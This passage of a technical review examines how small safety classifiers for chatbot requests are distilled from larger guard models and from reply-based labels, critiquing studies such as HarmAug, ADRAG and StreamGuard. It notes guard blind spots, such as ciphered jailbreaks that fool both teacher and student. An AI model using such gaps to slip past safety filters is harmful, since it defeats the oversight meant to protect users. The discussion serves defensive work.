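| Labels alone | 0.517 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| Teacher sees only the run-time features | 0.522 | 0.402 | 0.241 |
| Teacher sees only the signal | 0.557 | 0.380 | 0.205 |
| Teacher sees both | 0.566 | 0.417 | 0.252 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in whether the teacher had the signal, and having it improved the student by 0.044, 0.015 and 0.011. On two datasets, a teacher that saw only the signal ranked poorly, and its student did worse than one trained on labels alone. All the scores are probably slightly high, because Yang and colleagues used the test data to choose each model's best training epoch. They also found that the signal helped more when positive labels were scarcer, which is encouraging for request classifiers because harmful requests are rare.

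Yang and colleagues then made an artificial signal from the same random noise as the labels and varied how closely the two matched, up to an exact copy. As the match improved, the student first got better and then got worse.

They found a milder version of this on Amazon search logs, where the task was to rank products by how likely the customer was to buy them. The scores below are relative to a model trained on labels alone.

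| What the teacher also saw | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| The product's position in the results | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Whether the customer clicked on it | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Whether the customer added it to the cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |

The cart signal produced the best teacher but the worst of the three students that learned from a signal. Yang and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, and a difference of 0.009 may be noise. The evidence is clearer that the teacher's accuracy hardly mattered, since the click teacher scored almost twice as high as the position teacher but its student scored only 0.004 higher. Distillation also barely beat a simpler method. A student that learned from all three teachers scored 1.112, while a model that learned to predict clicks and then purchases scored 1.077.

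Like the cart signal, a reply can be an overly strong signal. If a request's label records whether the sampled reply was harmful, a teacher that reads the reply can recover the label almost exactly. This concern has since reached work on language models, where *PG-SFT* (2026) cites Yang and colleagues as a reason to use privileged signals selectively.

### Four simulated signals

Lopez-Paz and colleagues tested four kinds of signal in simulations with 50 run-time features and only 200 training examples. Both teacher and student were logistic regressions, which score an example by a weighted sum of its features. The student learned only from the teacher's unsoftened scores. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column follows from how they generated the data but isn't in their paper.

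| Signal | Classifier that keeps the signal | Classifier without it | Distilled student | Best possible without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the true boundary, where labels are noisy | 96 | 88 | 95 | About 96 |
| Clean versions of noisy features | 90 | 68 | 70 | 75 |
| The three features that determine the label | 98 | 89 | 97 | 100 |
| Three such features, chosen afresh for each example | 96 | 55 | 56 | Under 60 |

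Distillation worked for the distance from the boundary and for the fixed set of three features. Both are computed signals, since they depend only on the run-time features. They also make the teacher's task much easier, because it has to estimate only one weight for the distance, or three for the relevant features, while a student trained alone must estimate 50 weights from 200 examples. The student can then learn from teacher scores that follow a nearly correct rule.

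The other two are outside signals. The student can't remove the noise from its features, and nothing in them indicates which three matter for a given example. Most of the gap between 68% and 90% in the clean-feature experiment could therefore never close. But a student with enough data could have reached 75%, so this limit doesn't explain why distillation stopped at 70%. Lopez-Paz and colleagues don't consider that gain statistically significant, and they point out that the clean features are independent of the added noise, so the teacher has nothing useful to pass on. The variance example suggests another reason. The clean features determine the label exactly, so the teacher's scores on the training examples were probably close to 0 or 1, and training on them would be much like training on the labels.

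Lopez-Paz and colleagues compare the fourth signal to boxes drawn around the relevant object in each photograph. For a request classifier, the equivalent would be highlighting the phrase that makes each request harmful. The simulation seems too pessimistic for both, because a photograph usually shows where the object is, and a request's text often shows which phrase matters.

Asif, Dawood and Minhas (2018), in *A Generalized Meta-loss function for regression and classification using privileged information*, repeated the four experiments with a different loss, which relies less on the teacher when its prediction is far from the label, and got nearly the same results. The students reached 95%, 68%, 98% and 51%, compared with 87%, 68%, 87% and 50% for classifiers trained without the signal.

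None of these simulations included unlabeled examples. In Yang and colleagues' linear model, an outside signal helped because it let the student learn from such examples.

### Claims of a faster learning rate

Some theorists have argued that privileged information can speed up learning far more than the variance example suggests. Standard theory bounds a classifier's expected error by its training error plus a term that shrinks in proportion to (*d*/*n*)^α, where *n* is the number of examples and *d* is the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of classifiers is by the largest number of examples the class can label in every possible combination.

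The exponent α is 1/2 for hard problems and 1 for problems where the classifier can fit the training data without error. Ignoring constants, reducing the extra error to 0.001 takes 1,000 examples when α is 1 and a million when α is 1/2.

The argument for privileged learning starts with an imagined teacher who gives an SVM the correct slacks. The SVM could then satisfy all its constraints, which would make a hard problem easy. In *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, Pechyony and Vapnik (2010) extended this idea to other classifiers and gave conditions under which learning is much faster. Their analysis requires the privileged signal alone to be enough to express the best classifier, which Yang and colleagues consider a strong assumption.

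For distillation, Lopez-Paz and colleagues add the teacher's error, which shrinks as 1/*n*, to the student's error in copying the teacher, which shrinks as 1/*n*^α, with α above 1/2. The total can be smaller than the error of a student that learns alone, which shrinks only as 1/√*n*. They assume these rates rather than prove them, and support the value of α by arguing that a soft label contains more information than a yes-or-no label.

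The total also includes the teacher's flexibility and the error that remains when the student copies the teacher as well as possible. A guard model with billions of parameters is far more flexible than the simple teacher this argument works best for. If the guard model also reads the reply, the student's copying error includes the effect of anything in the reply that can't be predicted from the request, and more data can't reduce that part.

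Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found an error in Pechyony and Vapnik's analysis. The method they studied, Privileged ERM, jointly chooses a classifier *h*, which takes the run-time features as input, and a function φ, which uses the signal to determine which training examples to ignore. In Sharoni and Sabato's version, each ignored or misclassified example adds one point to the total that training minimises.

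Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that the VC dimension of the combined problem is the sum of the dimensions for *h* and φ. Sharoni and Sabato disproved this with a counterexample on three data points. They allowed *h* to produce the patterns 000, 001, 100 and 110, where 1 marks a misclassified point, and φ to produce 000, 001, 010 and 101, where 1 marks an ignored point. Each set has a VC dimension of 1, because neither contains all four combinations for any two of the points. In the combined problem, a point has a loss of 1 if either pattern has a 1 there, so pairing the patterns gives all eight possible results. The combined dimension is therefore 3 instead of 2.

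The correction is modest, since Sharoni and Sabato also proved that the combined dimension is at most about 14 times the sum of the two dimensions plus one. More importantly, they compared the error guarantee of Privileged ERM with that of ordinary training. If *d* is the VC dimension for *h* and *d\** is the one for φ, the privileged guarantee can be better only if *d\** is at most about 2.25*d*. When φ is too flexible, training can use it to ignore almost any example that *h* fits poorly, and the learned pattern of which examples to ignore may not hold for new data.

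This suggests that developers should simplify a signal before using it to decide which examples count. A function that reads a whole reply, or thousands of activations, may be far more flexible than a small request classifier, while one that reads a single harmfulness score is not. But the result concerns worst-case guarantees, so a particular signal could still help in practice. It also applies only to Privileged ERM with this way of counting errors. Sharoni and Sabato note that with common loss functions, the signal might help in another way if it identifies outliers that would otherwise distort training.

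Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, looked for a measure that doesn't depend on the training method. They distinguish a signal's potential, the advantage a predictor has when it keeps the signal at run time, from the part of that advantage that remains when the signal is removed. Their measure estimates the potential from training data. It compares how well candidate models fit the data with and without the signal, averaged over all the candidates considered before training.

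Bokov and colleagues tested the measure on two small problems. In the first, a model learned the shape of two overlapping clusters from eight points, with each point's cluster as the signal. Across different amounts of overlap, the measure correlated at 0.91 with the gain on test data. In the second, a model learned a circular boundary from 50 points when the labels near it were unreliable. The signal was a rough distance to the boundary, and as they added noise to it, both the measure and the gain in accuracy fell to zero. In both problems, the models with and without the signal shared the same parameters, so removing the signal required no approximation. The tests therefore don't show how well the measure would predict gains for a request classifier, which may be unable to reproduce much of what its teacher learned from a reply.

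## Copying the scores of a larger guard model

The most common training-time signal is the score that a larger guard model, the teacher, assigns to the same request the student is given. The teacher computes this score from the request alone, so the student doesn't need facts missing from the text, although it may be too small to reproduce the teacher's scores. The teacher mainly provides cheap labels, which should help most when developers have many unlabeled requests.

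### From raw requests to a threshold

Developers collect requests, score them with the teacher, train the student and set a threshold. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) explain these steps in detail in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, the compression study described earlier. They wanted a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor (CPU) instead of a graphics processor.

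They collected about 97,000 training requests from 24 public datasets and removed any whose text matched a request in the test set. Before training, they set aside 600 harmless requests for testing, many of which look suspicious. They needed these 600 to measure false alarms because every other source in the test set contained only harmful requests.

To choose a teacher, they compared several guard models and picked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, which had the best F1 and the fewest false alarms. They used the same test set for this comparison and for later evaluating the students, so the teacher's reported scores may be slightly too high. Labeling all the requests took about eight hours on one graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The teacher returned a verdict and a harm category, so the students learned from hard labels instead of probabilities.

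About 68% of the requests were safe and only about 1,300 involved self-harm, so a student could do well in training by almost never predicting self-harm. To prevent this, da Cruz Filho and colleagues gave extra weight to the positive examples of each category. The weight was the square root of the ratio of negative to positive examples, up to a maximum of 12, which gives a weight *w* of about 8 for self-harm. If a request has a probability *p* of belonging to a category, the best score for it under this weighting is

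*wp / (wp + 1 − p)*

A request with a one-in-nine chance of involving self-harm therefore scores 0.5, which is enough to flag it at the usual threshold.

Training a very small student without the weighting lowered recall from 48.7% to 26.0% and the false-positive rate from 16.7% to 9.0%. The paper calls this weighting the only decisive ingredient of its recipe. But the threshold was 0.5 in both cases, and lowering it for the unweighted student might have had much the same effect as the weighting.

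A company can set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms it can accept. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes the usual measure, which is the classifier's recall at the threshold where it flags a chosen small share of harmless requests. Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of harmless data. With 600 harmless requests, one false alarm changes the measured rate by 0.17 percentage points. Developers would need about 110,000 harmless requests to see even ten false alarms at the rate of one in 11,000 from the worked example above.

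da Cruz Filho and colleagues left the threshold at 0.5 for every model because their development set had no harmless requests. Tuning on it would have lowered the thresholds without revealing the cost in false alarms.

### Adding requests for the teacher to score

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) argue in *HarmAug* that public datasets contain too narrow a range of harmful requests for a small student to learn from, and they tested whether more requests would help. Their teacher was also the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and their student was DeBERTa, an encoder with 435 million parameters. An encoder reads the whole text in one pass and returns a score instead of writing out an answer. Both models can judge a request alone or together with a reply.

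The students' training data started with WildGuardMix, the labeled data released with WildGuard. Lee and colleagues then had a language model write 100,000 new harmful instructions and used each one three times, with a refusal, with a harmful reply and with no reply. The teacher labeled all 300,000 resulting examples.

The table gives each student's AUPRC on each test set, averaged over three training runs. The OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat tests use only requests, while the other two also include replies.

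| Test set | Student without new instructions | Student with new instructions | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.787 | 0.879 | 0.875 |
| ToxicChat | 0.684 | 0.755 | 0.482 |
| HarmBench | 0.881 | 0.884 | 0.896 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.834 | 0.827 | 0.813 |
| Average | 0.796 | 0.836 | 0.767 |

The average rose by 0.040, while the standard deviation between runs was about 0.006. Almost all the gain came from the two request-only test sets, which are the relevant ones for a request classifier. On WildGuardMix, where the original training data already resembled the test data, the new instructions didn't help.

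Average F1 rose only from 0.727 to 0.736, about one standard deviation. F1 depends on the threshold and AUPRC doesn't, so the student seems to have become better at ranking requests but to have a poorly placed threshold. On OpenAI Moderation, for example, the final student's AUPRC was about the same as the teacher's, but its F1 was 0.724 and the teacher's was 0.788. Resetting the threshold might close much of this gap.

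The AUPRC gain also depends on which model wrote the instructions. Lee and colleagues tried six models, and their main results use the one with the highest average AUPRC, which gave a gain of 0.040. The other five gave gains of 0.016 to 0.026. If Lee and colleagues chose the model by its test scores, 0.040 somewhat overstates the gain.

These figures measure the value of the new instructions and their labels together. They aren't transfer gains as defined earlier, because the student trained without the new instructions also learned from the teacher. Lee and colleagues don't report a useful control, which would be to label every new instruction harmful without using the teacher. In the 16 examples they print, the teacher scored 12 at 0.98 or higher and only one below 0.5, so for the rows without replies, its labels may have added little beyond the instructions themselves.

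Lee and colleagues tried soft labels at several temperatures, but hard labels gave the best average AUPRC, so they used hard labels throughout. Soft labels add almost no information when nearly every score is already close to 1, which may explain why they didn't help.

The format of the training rows mattered more. When Lee and colleagues removed the synthetic rows that had no reply, average AUPRC fell to 0.763, lower than with no synthetic data at all. A student that will judge requests without replies apparently needs many training examples without replies, even if the teacher has already labeled the same requests with replies attached.

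Among the DeBERTa students, average AUPRC rose with size, from 0.759 with 71 million parameters to 0.836 with 435 million. But a student based on Qwen2, a model designed to generate text, reached only 0.706 with 494 million parameters. Running the 435-million-parameter student on the WildGuardMix test set cost 2.2 cents, about a quarter of the teacher's 8.3 cents.

### How a student can beat its teacher

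The final student's average AUPRC is 0.07 higher than its teacher's, but almost all of this lead comes from ToxicChat. On the other three test sets, the student averages 0.863 and the teacher 0.861. The comparison on OpenAI Moderation is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the teacher 0.887 there, which is higher than the student's score.

The lead on ToxicChat probably comes from WildGuardMix's own labels. For each of its examples, the training loss gave equal weight to the dataset's label and the teacher's verdict. As explained earlier, this amounts to training on a blend of the two:

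| Dataset label | Teacher's verdict | Blended target |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 1 |
| Harmful | Harmless | 0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful | 0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 0 |

Suppose the labels and the teacher are each wrong on 10% of requests, independently of each other. They agree on 82% of requests and are wrong on only 1.2% of those, so the student gets firm targets that are nearly always correct. On the other 18%, the target is 0.5, which favours neither answer, so the student's score depends mostly on what it has learned from similar requests. The student can therefore be more accurate than both the labels and the teacher. This advantage shrinks if the labels and the teacher tend to be wrong on the same requests.

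The student can also learn a policy from the labels that differs from its teacher's. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of only 0.486 on ToxicChat, while WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, has 0.655. The WildGuardMix labels seem closer to what ToxicChat's annotators considered toxic. Before the new instructions, the distilled student already had an F1 of 0.612 there. A student trained on the labels alone might also have beaten Llama Guard 3, so beating a teacher isn't evidence that copying it helped.

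### Classifiers for ordinary processors

da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained six kinds of student, from a model that only counts words and short strings of characters to a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They compared the students with their teacher and with a version of Llama Guard 3 that has 1 billion parameters. They sometimes call both of these teachers, but the smaller one only helped to correct about 140 labels.

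Their test set has 6,361 rows, and its labels don't come from the teacher. It includes 3,000 adversarially worded requests and the 600 harmless requests. In the table, F1 is the average over seven harm categories on the adversarial requests, and false alarms are the share of harmless requests flagged. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Parameters | Adversarial F1 | False alarms (%) | Typical time on a CPU |
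|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8 (3.2–6.5) | Not measured |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 0.598 (0.575–0.618) | 11.5 (9.0–14.0) | Not measured |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8 (2.3–5.3) | 128 ms |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3 (8.0–12.8) | 24 ms |
| MiniLM student | 22 million | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7 (17.5–23.8) | 8 ms |
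| TextCNN student | About 4 million | 0.502 (0.475–0.526) | 20.8 (17.7–24.5) | 0.4 ms |
| Word-counting student | – | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2 (21.7–28.5) | 1 ms |

The abstract highlights the Qwen2.5 student's false-alarm rate of 3.8%, compared with the teacher's 4.8%. These rates correspond to 23 and 29 false alarms on the same 600 requests, and their intervals overlap heavily. Only the student's difference from the 1-billion-parameter model is clear. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues acknowledge this when they present the results, but they claim in their conclusion that the intervals support a lead over both models.

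When two models' intervals overlap, it is uncertain which model is better, but the overlap doesn't show that they are equally good. A paired test, which compares the models request by request, might settle the order. The intervals also reflect only the random choice of test requests, not variation between training runs, so training the same student again could give a different result.

da Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that students between 16 and about 2,000 times smaller than the teacher match it on adversarial text. The intervals don't support this for the smallest students. The whole interval for TextCNN, which is about 2,000 times smaller, is below the teacher's. The smallest student whose interval overlaps the teacher's is MiniLM, which is about 360 times smaller and flags a fifth of the harmless requests.

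On a separate set of plainly worded harmful requests, the teacher's F1 was 0.556. The best student, the word-counting model, scored 0.529. It was clearly better than the two smallest neural students, but its lead over the three larger ones was within the margin of error. The word-counting model gives many false alarms, but it is so simple that a neural student would have to beat it to justify the extra computation.

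The table also overstates the quality of the fastest version of the Qwen2.5 student. The 128-millisecond time is for a version compressed to 8-bit numbers, while the F1 and false-alarm figures are for the full-precision version. On the plainly worded requests, compression reduced F1 from 0.503 to 0.467. DistilBERT is about five times faster and catches more harmful requests, but it raises more false alarms. Because every threshold was fixed at 0.5, we can't tell whether DistilBERT separates harmful requests from harmless ones better or just flags more of both.

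This study also lacks a label-only control. All the students learned from the teacher's labels, apart from a few corrections. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had already translated the source datasets' own labels into the seven categories, but used them mostly to check the teacher. Training an identical student on the datasets' labels would have shown whether the teacher's were any better.

### How much of the teacher's gain survives

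*Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian et al., 2025) presents ADRAG, a system developed at Apple. For each request, ADRAG looks up similar past requests and gives them to the classifier with their labels. This can supply facts that a small model doesn't know. For example, someone who asks a music app for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed" may seem to be at risk of self-harm unless the classifier knows that this is a song title.

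The student still looks up examples after deployment, so the examples are run-time features. The lookup takes about 2 milliseconds out of a total of under 6. The student differs from the teacher only in that it is smaller, with 149 million parameters instead of 395 million, and was not trained on deliberately corrupted examples. To create those examples, Guo and colleagues had another model write misleading ones, varied the search method, included less similar examples and added typing errors. They trained the teacher to give the correct label anyway, then trained the student to match the teacher's scores.

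In one experiment, they trained all the models only on WildJailbreak and tested them on six datasets. The averages below give larger datasets more weight.

| Model | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, reads only the request | 395 million | 0.557 |
| With retrieved examples | 395 million | 0.563 |
| Teacher, also trained on corrupted examples | 395 million | 0.600 |
| Student | 149 million | 0.592 |

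The student has 0.592/0.600, or about 99%, of the teacher's score. But the baseline already has 93%, without retrieval or a teacher. A more informative figure is the share of the teacher's improvement that the student keeps:

*retained gain = (student − baseline) / (teacher − baseline)*

Here it is (0.592 − 0.557)/(0.600 − 0.557) = 0.035/0.043, or about 81%. The average also hides large differences between test sets:

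| Test set | Baseline | Teacher | Student | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.638 | 0.689 | 0.703 | 127% |
| Prosocial | 0.570 | 0.641 | 0.629 | 83% |
| ToxiGen | 0.395 | 0.451 | 0.418 | 41% |
| Dynahate | 0.528 | 0.516 | 0.518 | None to retain |

Another problem with the 81% figure is that its baseline is as large as the teacher. A baseline of the student's size would probably score lower, which would make the retained gain larger.

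Guo and colleagues' appendix does include a model of the student's size, trained directly with corrupted examples but no teacher. All the models in this comparison used retrieved examples. The directly trained model, with 149 million parameters, had an average F1 of 0.792 over ten test sets, compared with 0.821 for the distilled student and 0.831 for the teacher. The student therefore kept about 74% (0.029/0.039) of the teacher's advantage over the directly trained model.

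Of the figures here, the difference of 0.029 comes closest to measuring the gain from copying the teacher. The small model without a teacher had an advantage, since Guo and colleagues tried 600 training settings for it and only 100 for the student. But they report only the best result of each search, and not how much results varied between runs. In their training schedule, teacher and student learn together for part of the time. They don't compare this with ordinary distillation from a teacher that is already trained, so the experiment suggests that copying helped but doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on the schedule.

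The abstract also states that the student reaches 98.5% of WildGuard's performance. This figure matches the averages over the eight test sets that Guo and colleagues describe as outside the training distribution, where the student scores 0.849 and WildGuard scores 0.862. An ordinary fine-tuned model of 395 million parameters, with no retrieval or teacher, averages 0.842 on the same eight sets, or 97.7% of WildGuard's score.

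Even these eight test sets may not be entirely new to the system. Guo and colleagues say they filled the collection of past requests from the training portion of each dataset, so the student may have been able to look up labeled examples from the same dataset as the test request. They excluded the test requests themselves, but the task is still easier than classifying an unfamiliar kind of request.

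### Errors that the student inherits

A student tends to learn its teacher's systematic errors but not its random ones. If a teacher mislabels 10% of requests at random, 90% of any large group of similar harmful requests still have the correct label, so a well-trained student scores them about 0.9 and flags them all. If the same number of errors instead covers every request of one kind, such as fraud phrased as financial advice, the student gets only wrong labels for that kind and learns to let it through. More training data from the same teacher would reinforce the mistake.

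Na found that a 395-million-parameter encoder kept a strong F1 after random errors had corrupted a large share of its training labels. This is reassuring only for errors that don't depend on the request. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) finds the same limit in theory. In its analysis, a model learns a class correctly if its correct label is more common in the training data than each wrong label by a certain margin. A student that copies its teacher's top choice needs the same margin, so copying doesn't repair a class that the teacher has learned wrongly.

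The paper's remedy is to give the student the teacher's two most likely labels, which requires only that the correct label be more common than each alternative. This could help with harm categories, but when the only labels are harmful and harmless, the top two always include both.

da Cruz Filho and colleagues found two blind spots in their teacher. It often missed personal information in 1,711 synthetic records that were all designed to contain it, and it labeled as safe about 240 requests from collections made up entirely of harmful ones. They corrected or removed these rows. They could do so only because the source of each row showed what its label should be, and they warn that other blind spots would pass to the students unnoticed.

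The harmful advice category used by da Cruz Filho and colleagues may be an example. On the full test set, every model had an F1 of about 0.20 on this category and caught about 14% of such requests. They blame the category's definition, because models of very different sizes and designs all failed in the same way. But all the students learned from the same teacher, so their failures aren't independent evidence. If the teacher labeled most harmful advice as safe, its students would also fail, however clear the definition was.

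The form of a student's output can affect which of the teacher's labeling patterns it copies. Only 13 of the 25,997 unsafe labels in the main training data named more than one harm category. The Qwen2.5 student, which, like the teacher, writes its verdict as text, never named two categories for any test request. The students that score each category separately did so in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts.

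A human check can catch some errors before training. *Protect* (2025), a paper on a set of guard models for businesses, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose new labels with explanations, then reviewed samples of the changes by hand. This works for changes that the teacher proposes, but it is much less effective for harmful requests that were originally labeled safe and that the teacher also labels safe.

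Random checks of ordinary traffic have the same weakness. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and the teacher misses 26% of them, as Llama Guard 3 did in this test, it passes about 26 harmful requests along with nearly a million harmless ones. Someone who reviews 1,000 of the passed requests at random has about a 1 in 40 chance of finding a harmful one. Reviewers would do better to check requests on which the teacher disagrees with another guard model or with the source of the data.

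Some apparent errors are faults in the test set. Zaratiana and colleagues inspected a sample of their small guard model's mistakes on five test sets and judged that a substantial share came from ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. A student could therefore score a point below its teacher without making more real errors.

### Narrow requests and misleading examples

A student may also fail on kinds of request that its training data doesn't cover. When Guo and colleagues trained only on WildJailbreak, the baseline had an F1 of 0.946 on that dataset but 0.395 on ToxiGen, which consists of statements about minority groups. Even with retrieved examples, the teacher reached only 0.451 on ToxiGen, so a student could learn little from its scores there.

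Lee and colleagues measured the variety of their training requests by automatically grouping similar ones. Their new instructions increased the number of groups from 65 to 332. The benefit diminished as they added more instructions, possibly because the language model wrote each one independently and began to repeat itself. They asked the model only for harmful instructions, so a company whose main problem is false alarms would also need new harmless requests, especially ones that look harmful.

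Adding more requests doesn't help if the teacher can't classify them accurately. Both Lee and colleagues' student and its teacher performed poorly on CipherChat, a jailbreak that hides requests in a numerical code, with AUPRC below 0.5 for each. If this teacher had labeled thousands of generated encoded requests, many of the labels would probably have been poor. Instead, Lee and colleagues trained both models further on 25 encoded request-reply pairs known to be harmful, mixed with the original training data. The student's AUPRC on the attack rose above 0.9, while the teacher still performed poorly. The test is too small to show that the student would detect other codes.

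Retrieval adds a risk, because the retrieved example can resemble the request but have the opposite label. Guo and colleagues give the example of a harmless remark about disliking the colour black, for which the system might retrieve a racist statement with similar wording. On Dynahate, a collection of hate speech and harmless text that resembles it, 71% of the pairs of request and retrieved example had opposite labels, compared with only about 1% on ToxicChat.

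On Dynahate, adding retrieved examples without special training reduced F1 from 0.528 to 0.471. Training on corrupted examples raised the teacher's F1 to 0.516, and the student reached 0.518. Both scored slightly below the baseline, which used no retrieved examples.

The rise in the average from 0.563 to 0.600 may not be entirely due to the corrupted examples either. The model trained without them used only very similar examples, so it found one for 0.5% of WildJailbreak requests and 14% of ToxicChat requests. The teacher and student accepted looser matches, which raised those shares to 99% and 79%. Guo and colleagues would have had to test both kinds of training with the same similarity threshold to separate the two effects.

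## Learning from the replies that requests produced

A reply adds information that the request doesn't contain, whereas a larger guard model works from the same text as its student. Developers send each training request to the protected model and have a person or a guard model judge whether the reply is harmful. The request classifier then learns to predict that judgment from the request alone.

The question changes from "is this request harmful?" to "will this model answer it harmfully?" If *M* is the protected model and *x* is the request, the new target is

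*r_M(x) = P(M's reply is harmful | x)*

A request that the model reliably refuses therefore has a target close to 0, however dangerous it is.

### Seven models and the same 6,000 requests

Mishra and colleagues measured how much the two questions differ. They took 6,000 requests from four public sources and had seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families answer each one once. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judged whether each reply complied with a malicious intent, which produced 41,944 labeled request-reply pairs. On a sample of 1,050 pairs, Gemini agreed with one human annotator 95% of the time and with the other 93%, and the two annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time.

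Only 1,535 replies (3.66%) were harmful. The source datasets label 3,178 of the requests malicious, and these requests account for about 22,000 request-reply pairs. At least 93% of the replies to these requests were therefore safe, even if all the harmful replies were among them.

This figure is weaker evidence about plainly harmful requests than it seems, because only 520 of the malicious requests are direct harmful instructions. The other 2,658 are prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions and needn't have a harmful aim. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) used only direct harmful requests, 876 of them, and found that four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time.

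The models also failed on different requests. Of the 6,000 requests, 509 drew a harmful reply from at least one model. Of those, 159 drew one from exactly one model, and only 18 drew one from all seven. But related models tended to fail together. On 43 requests, all three Gemma models gave harmful replies and no model from another family did. The share of harmful replies ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in the study.

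Reply labels are therefore much more lopsided than request labels. In this corpus, 53% of requests are malicious but under 4% of replies are harmful, so developers need about 14 times as many requests to collect the same number of positive examples. Mishra and colleagues found that plain training didn't work well on such data. They compared six remedies, including repeating harmful pairs until they made up 20% of the training data. The best remedy depended on the classifier.

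### How much the request gives away

Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on requests with their replies, then tested each with and without the reply. The table gives AUPRC scores. A random classifier would score about 0.036.

| Classifier | Request alone | Request and reply |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
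| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |

The first column shows how well each classifier works without the reply, which can understate how much information the request contains. Llama Guard 3 scores near chance there because it learned to depend on the reply. The other four did much better on the same requests. Mishra and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on requests alone might do better still, but they didn't train one. A request-only student can therefore probably reach the column's best score, 0.510, and its real limit may be higher.

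Some of the gap between the columns comes from mixing seven models. Across the whole corpus, a classifier that knew how many of the seven models fail on each request, but not which model is about to answer, could flag the 350 requests on which at least two fail. It would catch 90% of the harmful replies with a precision of 56%, for an F1 of 0.69. On the test set, the four weaker classifiers had an F1 of 0.53 to 0.54 without the reply and 0.65 to 0.70 with it. In principle, much of their gain from reading the reply could therefore come from knowing the request better. A company guarding a single model has an easier task, because all its labels come from that model.

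Classifiers also need little of the reply. With the first 30%, the five classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they had with the full reply, and Llama Guard 3 rose from 0.05 to about 0.78. For four of the five, most of the gain came from the first 10%. An opening such as "I can't help with" or "Sure! Here is how" already shows whether the model is complying or refusing. A request-only student is therefore mainly missing the model's decision to comply or refuse, which should be much easier to predict than the content of the reply.

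This result also supports an alternative to the request-only student. A company can let the protected model start replying, check the opening of the reply, and stop the model if necessary. This wastes some computing and either delays the reply briefly or risks showing the user some harmful text.

Some safe requests produce harmful replies. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) sorts 1,250 replies by whether the request and the reply are harmful in each of four categories, and calls it "drift" when a request that is safe in a category gets a reply that is harmful in it. In the violence category, 29% of drifting replies fell short of the top rating for relevance, compared with 8% of all replies to harmful requests. Replies that stray from the request are presumably hard to predict from it. Still, labels based on the replies mark these requests as risky, whereas labels based on the requests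 alone would teach a classifier to let them through.

### One request, many possible replies

Chatbots sample their replies, so a label based on a single reply depends partly on chance. Larsen generated 20 replies to each of the 876 harmful requests, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature here controls how randomly the chatbot picks its words, not how much a teacher's scores are softened. A judge model marked each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests drew more than one kind of reply.

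For Llama 3.1 8B, the label based on one reply matched the label based on the full set of samples 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word, and 90.3% at the highest temperature. Some of the disagreement comes from the judges, since two judge models gave the same label to only 89.1% of the replies they both read.

The instability was concentrated in a few topics. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label, which was true of 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text and none of the 15 about self-harm. Requests that a model complied with more often also tended to be less stable, so labels for jailbreaks, which Larsen didn't test, may well be noisier.

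Developers can reduce the noise by sampling several replies and averaging the verdicts. The average of 16 verdicts has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single one.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, used such averages to train StreamGuard, a guard that reads a reply while the protected model is writing it. For a request *x* and the first *t* tokens of a reply, *y₁…y_t*, they sampled *M* continuations *c₁*, …, *c_M* and had a judge score each completed reply from 0 to 1. The training target is the average score:

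*v = (1/M) Σ judge(x, y₁…y_t followed by c_m)*

To train StreamGuard, researchers drew four continuations of each partial reply from each of four Llama and Qwen models, 16 in all, and used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard as the judge. StreamGuard learned the averages of the judge's scores as soft labels, so it needs neither the continuations nor the judge at run time. An opening such as "To build a bomb, first you must" gets a high target before anything harmful appears, while a neutral word such as "The" doesn't, even if the original reply turned out harmful. At *t* = 0, when the reply is still empty, this target would be an estimate of *r_M(x)* for a mixture of models, which is what a request-only student should learn.

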